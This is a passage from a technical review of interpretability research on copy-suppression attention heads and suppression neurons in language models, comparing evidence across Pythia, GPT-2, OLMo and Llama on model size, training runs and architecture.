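The circuits also tend to contain more components in larger models. Tigges and colleagues compared model size with the average number of attention heads and feed-forward blocks in each circuit over training. The correlation was 0.72 for both the Mary and John task and subject-verb agreement, 0.9 for Greater-Than and 0.6 for choosing a pronoun. With only six models, a correlation as strong as 0.72 would arise by chance about one time in ten, so the trend on the Mary and John task is suggestive at best.

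They interpret the growth as a diffusion of roles, in which larger models have more heads doing the same job but not necessarily more specialised ones. If this applies to suppression, a larger model should depend less on any single suppression head. Dahiya and Blondin's removal results fit that prediction.

| Model | Total heads | Share of mature LD lost without the main suppressing head |
|---|---|---|
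| 160M | 144 | 70% |
| 410M | 384 | 57% |
| 1B | 128 | 49% |

The 1B model depends least on its main suppressing head even though it has the fewest heads, so the number of available heads can't explain the trend. The larger models might spread suppression across several heads, or their name movers might be strong enough for the model to predict Mary without much suppression. Self-repair could also hide more of the damage in larger models. Replacing all of a model's suppression heads at once would help distinguish these possibilities, but Dahiya and Blondin identified a validated group of these heads only in the 160M models.

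If the trend continues beyond 1B, the method that found L8H9 may work less well on larger models, because it selects the one head whose removal does the most damage. In a 2.8B model with 1,024 heads, suppression could be strong overall even if each suppression head has only a small effect. Failing to find one dominant suppressor there would therefore be weak evidence that suppression is absent.

Tigges and colleagues also found that circuit membership fluctuates more during training in the 70M and 160M models than in larger ones. Circuit size may explain part of this difference. If a circuit of 10 components swaps one for another, the old and new circuits share 9 of the 11 components that appear in either, a similarity of 82 percent. The same swap in a circuit of 100 gives 98 percent. The greater stability in larger models therefore doesn't show that their individual suppression heads keep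 their roles for longer.

### Where the suppression heads are

Dividing the position of a head's layer by the total number of layers gives a depth that can be compared across models. L8H9, for example, is in the ninth of 12 layers, so its depth is 75 percent. The last column below shows how many of the copying heads that Dahiya and Blondin selected at the floor are in earlier layers than the suppressing head.

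| Model | Suppressing head | Layer | Relative depth | Copying heads in earlier layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | L8H9 | 9th of 12 | 75% | 12 of 21 |
| 410M | L12H12 | 13th of 24 | 54% | 6 of 17 |
| 1B | L11H0 | 12th of 16 | 75% | 13 of 22 |

The heads at 160M and 1B have exactly the same relative depth, but the one at 410M is close to the middle of the network. This exception rules out a fixed position, and three heads are too few to establish a typical one. The result also depends on choosing a single head per model. If the 410M model had another suppression head three quarters of the way through, with a slightly smaller effect, the table would not include it.

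A head's position relative to the copying heads may matter more than its relative depth in the network. If these heads copy-suppress, at least some copying should come before them, and it does for all three. Copying heads begin later at 410M, in the 11th of 24 layers, compared with the third of 12 at 160M and the fourth of 16 at 1B. L12H12 is relatively early in the 410M model but still comes after six copying heads.

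This is a weak test of copy suppression, because almost any head in the second half of these models would pass it. The copying heads were also selected early in training, and some may have changed function by the time the suppressing head matures.

The name movers' positions would be more informative. In the 160M model, L8H9 probably lowers John because its input doesn't yet include the name movers' promotion of Mary. L12H12 and L11H0 also lower John. If the same explanation holds for them, most name movers in each model should be in the same layer as that model's head or in later layers. Tigges and colleagues list the individual name movers only for the 160M model, so their published circuit can't confirm this at the other two sizes.

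### Copy suppression in GPT-2 Medium and larger models

The evidence for a shared mechanism is the most limited. In GPT-2 Medium, a larger model with 24 layers and 384 heads, McDougall and colleagues repeated only one of the tests they had run on L10H7's parameters, the attention test. They ran it on every head to see which ones match a predicted token with the same token in the text.

In GPT-2 Medium, the two heads that best matched predicted tokens were both among the three that counted most against the correct name on the Mary and John task. If the two measurements were unrelated, the chance of this would be about 1 in 25,000. The heads that best match predicted tokens therefore tend to be suppression heads in GPT-2 Medium, as in GPT-2 Small.

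McDougall and colleagues don't report an OV test or a CSPA score for these two GPT-2 Medium heads, so there is no figure to compare with L10H7's 76.9 percent. They ruled out simple matching of similar vectors in GPT-2 Small, but don't report whether they did so in GPT-2 Medium. The third strongly negative head did not stand out on the attention test and may find the tokens it suppresses in another way.

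Copy suppression seems to be less clean in models beyond GPT-2 Medium. In a post accompanying the paper, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing write that they found no other head as clean as L10H7 when they projected heads' outputs onto unembedding directions. They infer that copy suppressors in larger models don't rely on those directions alone.

A head can suppress a token without being clean in this sense. Suppose a head attends to "love" and writes a vector of length 5. One part, of length 3, points directly against the unembedding vector for "love", and the other, of length 4, is at right angles to it. The head lowers the logit for "love" as much as if it had written only the first part. But a projection onto the unembedding direction discards the second part, which might lower the logits of related words or carry information to later layers. Such a head would get a lower CSPA score than L10H7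 if the discarded part had a large effect on the model's predictions.

The three Pythia heads could be of this kind, but Dahiya and Blondin did not test the heads' QK and OV circuits across the vocabulary. McDougall and colleagues did run that test for L10H7. Dahiya and Blondin's closest evidence of a shared mechanism is that all three heads depend indirectly on the first feed-forward block, which could be true whether a head detects repetition or responds to predictions.

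For models of about 7B parameters and above, these studies report behavioural results but don't measure individual suppression heads. McDougall and colleagues mention that they kept finding heads in Llama models whose OV circuits had mostly negative eigenvalues, but they give no model sizes or counts. Those heads may be able to suppress tokens, but eigenvalues alone don't show that they do.

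## Whether suppression recurs across architectures and training runs

All models in the main Pythia suite were trained on text in the same order, so a pattern that recurs across sizes could still depend on that order. Retraining one size under different conditions tests for this. Other model families can show whether the pattern depends on Pythia's design.

### Nine more runs at 160M

Dahiya and Blondin tested nine runs from PolyPythia, a collection of retrained Pythia models. Three runs changed the random seed, three changed the order of the training data, and three changed the initial parameters. At each run's floor, the researchers replaced the second John in the prompt with a third name and measured the logit difference again.

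| What changed | Accuracy at the floor | Logit difference | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 30.7% | −0.688 | −0.106 |
| Random seed | 14.7% | −1.406 | −0.343 |
| Random seed | 25.3% | −1.104 | +0.075 |
| Data order | 30.7% | −1.074 | +0.176 |
| Data order | 19.3% | −1.514 | −0.161 |
| Data order | 36.3% | −0.868 | +0.161 |
| Initial parameters | 29.0% | −0.927 | −0.069 |
| Initial parameters | 35.7% | −0.548 | +0.315 |
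| Initial parameters | 27.3% | −1.116 | +0.392 |

Accuracy fell below chance in all nine runs, averaging 27.7 percent at its lowest. Seven runs dipped lower than the released model's 31.7 percent, so that model isn't an unusually strong example. The dip also appeared in the runs with a new data order, so one odd stretch of text around step 2,000 probably didn't cause it. The depth of the dip varied more within groups of runs than between them, so these results don't suggest that data order or initialisation controls it.

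The edit raised the logit difference in every run, by 1.076 on average, and left almost no average preference for either name. But editing the text can't show what any head contributes, and Dahiya and Blondin did not trace a suppression head in these runs. The results therefore show that the early preference for John recurs, but not whether suppression does.

At this size, the only repeated evidence for suppression still comes from the released model and the one Dahiya and Blondin retrained. In the retrained model, copying became harmful before suppression helped.

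### Two GPT-2 runs from Stanford

Dahiya and Blondin also examined two GPT-2 Small models that a Stanford group had trained independently. They chose the head that did the most damage when replaced at the end of training, then measured its effect at step 1,500. At both steps, they also replaced the first feed-forward block's output with its output on a prompt without the repetition.

| | First run | Second run |
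|---|---|---|
| Logit difference at step 1,500 | −1.475 | −1.741 |
| Change from replacing the block's output | +1.123 | +1.472 |
| Change from replacing the chosen head | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Mature logit difference | 3.408 | 3.647 |
| Change from replacing the block's output | −4.081 | −4.607 |
| Change from replacing the chosen head | −1.928 | −1.506 |
| Chosen head | L10H10 | L10H7 |

At step 1,500, information about the repetition was already hurting both models' performance, while the head each would later depend on had almost no effect. By the end of training, replacing that head removed 57 percent of the logit difference in one run and 41 percent in the other. In Pythia, too, the harm appeared before the head had much effect, but in both cases choosing the head at the end of training makes this result more likely.

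The two Stanford heads have different head numbers, and one has the same number as L10H7 in OpenAI's GPT-2 Small. Neither fact matters much because, as in Pythia, head numbers have no fixed meaning across runs. A head's layer matters more, and both Stanford heads are in the 11th of 12 layers, but two heads are too few to establish a typical position.

It is less certain that the two Stanford heads are suppression heads. The selection method could also pick a name mover, and Dahiya and Blondin don't report these heads' attention or output projections, which they did report for the Pythia heads. The early result has a similar limitation, since replacing the first feed-forward block's output doesn't show that copying heads caused the harm.

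Work on subject-verb agreement also suggests that individual heads are less stable than their functions. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) describes a study of Pythia 1B and ten seeds of Pythia 410M in which accuracy settled by step 2,000, but the heads responsible for it kept changing after that in every seed. By contrast, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that a set of causally important neurons (individual units of the feed-forward blocks) in Pythia 1B shrank from 555 to 83 between two checkpoints, and 70 of those 83 had been in the larger set.

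Suppression heads need not behave like agreement heads, but the runs tested so far suggest that they are similar. Harmful use of the repetition appears before the helpful head, and this order is more stable across runs than which head becomes the helpful one. The order is well supported in the two Pythia 160M runs and more tentative in GPT-2, where both sides of the comparison are less specific.

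### Copy suppression without tied embeddings or dropout

McDougall and colleagues found the strongest negative heads in GPT-2 Small and the Stanford GPT-2 models, and weaker copy suppression in Pythia. Two differences might explain this. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding (tied embeddings), whereas Pythia uses separate matrices. GPT-2 was also trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero, and Pythia was not.

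Tied embeddings could make a copy suppression head easier to build. The head has to compare a predicted token p with a token t earlier in the text. If u(p) is the unembedding vector of p, e(t) is the embedding vector of t, and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices, a simplified attention score is

score = u(p)ᵀ W_QK e(t).

With tied embeddings, e(t) = u(t). A W_QK that behaves like the identity matrix then compares u(p) directly with u(t), and the score tends to be high when the two tokens match. The output is just as simple. If the OV circuit multiplies what it reads by −c, it changes the attended token's logit by −c|u(t)|², which is always negative for positive c. With separate matrices, the head has to learn how each token's embedding relates to its unembedding, and a single linear map has to work across the vocabulary. (Real heads can only approximate the identity, because their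 matrices act on a small part of the residual stream.)

The shortcut from tied embeddings may matter less in a trained model than the algebra suggests. McDougall and colleagues deleted the original embedding from GPT-2 Small's residual stream just after the first feed-forward block, and the average loss on 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. Later heads therefore seem to get a token's identity mainly from that block's output, which isn't the same vector as the token's unembedding. Tied embeddings might still help a head start to form early in training, before later layers have learned to rely on the block.

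Tied embeddings can also make copy suppression heads seem more common than they are, because a head that only matches similar vectors can look like one that responds to predictions. McDougall and colleagues ruled this out for L10H7, but a search without their control could appear to find more copy suppression heads in GPT-2, which has tied embeddings, than in Pythia, which does not, even if both models had the same number.

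That can't explain the weaker result in Pythia, which came from measuring how much each head directly lowered the correct token's logit. This score doesn't depend on tied embeddings. But on the Mary and John task, heads score well by lowering the logit for "Mary", whereas Pythia 160M's main suppression head, L8H9, lowers the logit for "John". It could therefore suppress strongly and still score poorly, so some of the apparent weakness may come from which name the score tracks. The other test, on repeated random tokens, avoids this problem, but logit contributions still aren't on a common scale across models.

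Dropout might encourage copy suppression by rewarding models that tolerate missing activations, since copy suppression provides some of that tolerance through self-repair.

The comparison between GPT-2 and Pythia shows that copy suppression requires neither tied embeddings nor dropout. It doesn't show how much either feature contributes to the strength of suppression, because the models also differ in their training data and in how they represent position. Separating the two effects would require training four otherwise identical models, one for each combination of tied or untied embeddings with or without dropout.

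### OLMo

The evidence from a third model family, OLMo, covers only one position in the prompt. Dahiya and Blondin tested OLMo-1B at step 1,000, after about 4 billion tokens, and again at the end of training. They replaced the residual stream at the second "John" in layers 4 to 7 with its state from a prompt that did not repeat the name.

| | Step 1,000 | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 43.7% | 100% |
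| Logit difference | −0.220 | +4.425 |
| Change after replacement | +0.0448 (0.0349 to 0.0549) | −5.137 (−5.257 to −5.018) |

The state at the second John slightly hurts the early model and strongly helps the mature one. Replacing it removes only about a fifth of the early model's preference for John. In the mature model, the same replacement reverses the preference for Mary, and the model then prefers John by 0.712.

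As in the largest Pythia models, the reversal doesn't identify a suppression head, because replacing the state at the second John could also disrupt S-inhibition heads. Dahiya and Blondin did not search OLMo's heads individually, and with only two checkpoints they could not tell whether accuracy was lowest before or after step 1,000.

OLMo-2, a later version, shows a related order on a different task. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested prompts that used either two labels twice each or four labels once each. The 1B model already copied repeated labels at its first tested checkpoint, after 21 billion tokens. Removing 16 duplicate-token heads at that checkpoint lowered the repeated label's margin from +0.11 to −1.96.

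When no label repeated, the model still produced one on 60 to 73 percent of prompts at the first three checkpoints, compared with 3 to 17 percent at the last three. It therefore learned not to do this somewhere between 315 billion and 839 billion tokens, later than the end of Pythia's training run. The 7B model produced a label on 17 percent of these prompts at its first checkpoint, after 42 billion tokens, so its checkpoints don't show the order.

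Withholding a label resembles suppression because the model stops giving an answer that is available in the prompt. But the experiment doesn't show a head attending to a label and lowering its logit, and a model could also learn to withhold a label by raising the logits of other tokens. The 1B model is another example of a model learning to copy before it learns to withhold, but the result doesn't show when suppression heads form in OLMo-2.

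### Negative OV circuits in Llama

The only evidence of copy suppression in Llama is an informal remark that some heads have mostly negative OV eigenvalues. Such a head tends to write the opposite of what it reads, but this doesn't necessarily lower the attended token's logit in a model with separate embedding and unembedding matrices.

For example, if a head reads a token as (1, 0) and writes (−1, 0), the effect on the token's logit depends on the token's unembedding vector.

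| Unembedding vector | Change in the token's logit |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | +1 |

The head might also be removing information that later layers no longer need, without affecting which token comes next. The remark is a good reason to test Llama heads for suppression, but it isn't enough to count Llama as another family where suppression recurs. It also doesn't show when the heads formed.

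### Suppression neurons

Suppression also occurs in feed-forward blocks, where the evidence across seeds and model families is stronger. Each neuron in a block has a fixed output vector, which the block multiplies by the neuron's activation and adds to the residual stream. The dot products of that vector with the unembedding vectors show which tokens the neuron directly makes more or less likely.

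In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) identified suppression neurons, which lower the logits of a related group of tokens, and prediction neurons, which raise them. One suppression neuron lowers the logits of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. They found these neurons from the shape of their effects across the vocabulary, using kurtosis, which measures how much of a distribution is in its tails, and skew, which measures whether it leans towards positive or negative values. If a neuron lowers the logits of 10 tokens out of 1,000 by 3 and leaves the rest alone, its effects have a kurtosis of about 98 and a skew of about −9.8, compared with 3 and 0 for a normal distribution.

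The researchers applied a version of this test to all the neurons in five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different seeds. Prediction neurons became more common after the middle of the network, and suppression neurons became much more common at the very end. This pattern was very consistent across seeds. To check whether it depended on tied embeddings, they repeated the analysis on five Pythia models from 410M to 6.9B parameters and found largely the same result.

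Unlike copy suppression heads, these neurons don't attend to earlier tokens, and a neuron that suppresses years can lower every year's logit whether or not a year has appeared in the text. Both may still correct predictions that are too strong. Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons activate far more often when the next token belongs to the group they suppress. They suggest that the neurons respond when such a token is plausible but not certain.

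Prediction and suppression neurons also tend to appear in the last layers of OLMo-7B, according to *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025). *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) covers models that pass the residual stream through the same block of layers several times. In most of them, these neurons tend to be in the final layers, which run only once. Ouro is an exception. It has such neurons inside the repeated block, so it may adjust its predictions several times before producing an output. The analysis combines prediction and suppression neurons, so it doesn't show how much of this pattern comes from suppression neurons.

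No published study appears to have established when suppression neurons form during training. The closest, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025), followed five Stanford GPT-2 Small models through training. It counted a neuron as universal if its activations correlated strongly enough with those of a neuron in another model. At the main threshold, the share of universal neurons rose from 4.74 percent at step 100,000 to 5.71 percent at step 300,000. More than 90 percent of the universal neurons in the last two layers remained universal from one checkpoint to the next.

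Suppression neurons are concentrated in late layers, so many may already have been stable by step 100,000. But Nandan and colleagues did not separate them from other universal neurons. Their first checkpoint is also a quarter of the way through training, too late to show whether suppression neurons form before or after copying heads. Their models come from the same collection as the two Stanford runs described above, so it should be possible to compare heads and neurons at earlier checkpoints.

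### Model families without direct evidence

Recent work hasn't filled the gap for attention heads in other families. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) tracks a measure of "standing suppression" through ten checkpoints each of Pythia 410M, 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B, using 2,000 Mary and John prompts. This extends the range of sizes, but only within Pythia. Its regular checkpoints skip from step 1,000 to step 5,000, the period in which L8H9 becomes active. The paper tests for associations across checkpoints without altering training, so it can't show what causes suppression to develop.

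No published study appears to trace how suppression heads form in Gemma, Qwen or a mixture-of-experts model. The same tests should work on mixture-of-experts models that keep ordinary attention heads and divide only their feed-forward blocks among experts. OLMoE is one candidate, but its earliest released checkpoint comes well after the stage of training when suppression heads appear in Pythia. Models without attention need a broader test, such as whether any component lowers the logit of a repeated token that earlier components have promoted.

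The table gives the strongest claim that the evidence supports for each family.

| Family | Measure | Result | Strongest supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, nine PolyPythia runs | Accuracy and an edit to the second John | All below chance; the edit helps in all nine | The early preference for John recurs |
| Pythia 160M, released and retrained | Replacement of groups of heads | Copying is harmful before suppression helps | The order recurs in two runs |
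| GPT-2 Small, OpenAI | Parameter tests and CSPA score | 76.9% for L10H7 | A mature head copy-suppresses; its formation date is unknown |
| GPT-2 Small, two Stanford runs | Replacement of one late-acting head | −0.002 at step 1,500; −1.928 and −1.506 at maturity | A head that helps later is inert during the early failure |
| OLMo-1B | Replacement of the state at the second John | +0.0448 early; −5.137 at maturity | The effect of one position reverses |
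| OLMo-2 1B | Copying and withholding labels | Copying by 21 billion tokens; withholding after 315 billion | Copying comes before a related form of restraint |
| Llama | OV eigenvalues | Mostly negative in some heads | Some heads might be able to suppress tokens |
| GPT-2 Medium and Pythia, feed-forward neurons | Shape of effects on the vocabulary | Suppression neurons concentrated in the last layers | Their position recurs across seeds and two families |
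| OLMo-7B and looped models, feed-forward neurons | Location of prediction and suppression neurons | Mostly late, but inside Ouro's repeated block | These neurons recur, but their position depends on the design |
| Gemma, Qwen, mixture-of-experts and non-transformer models | No direct test of suppression heads found | None | The question is open |
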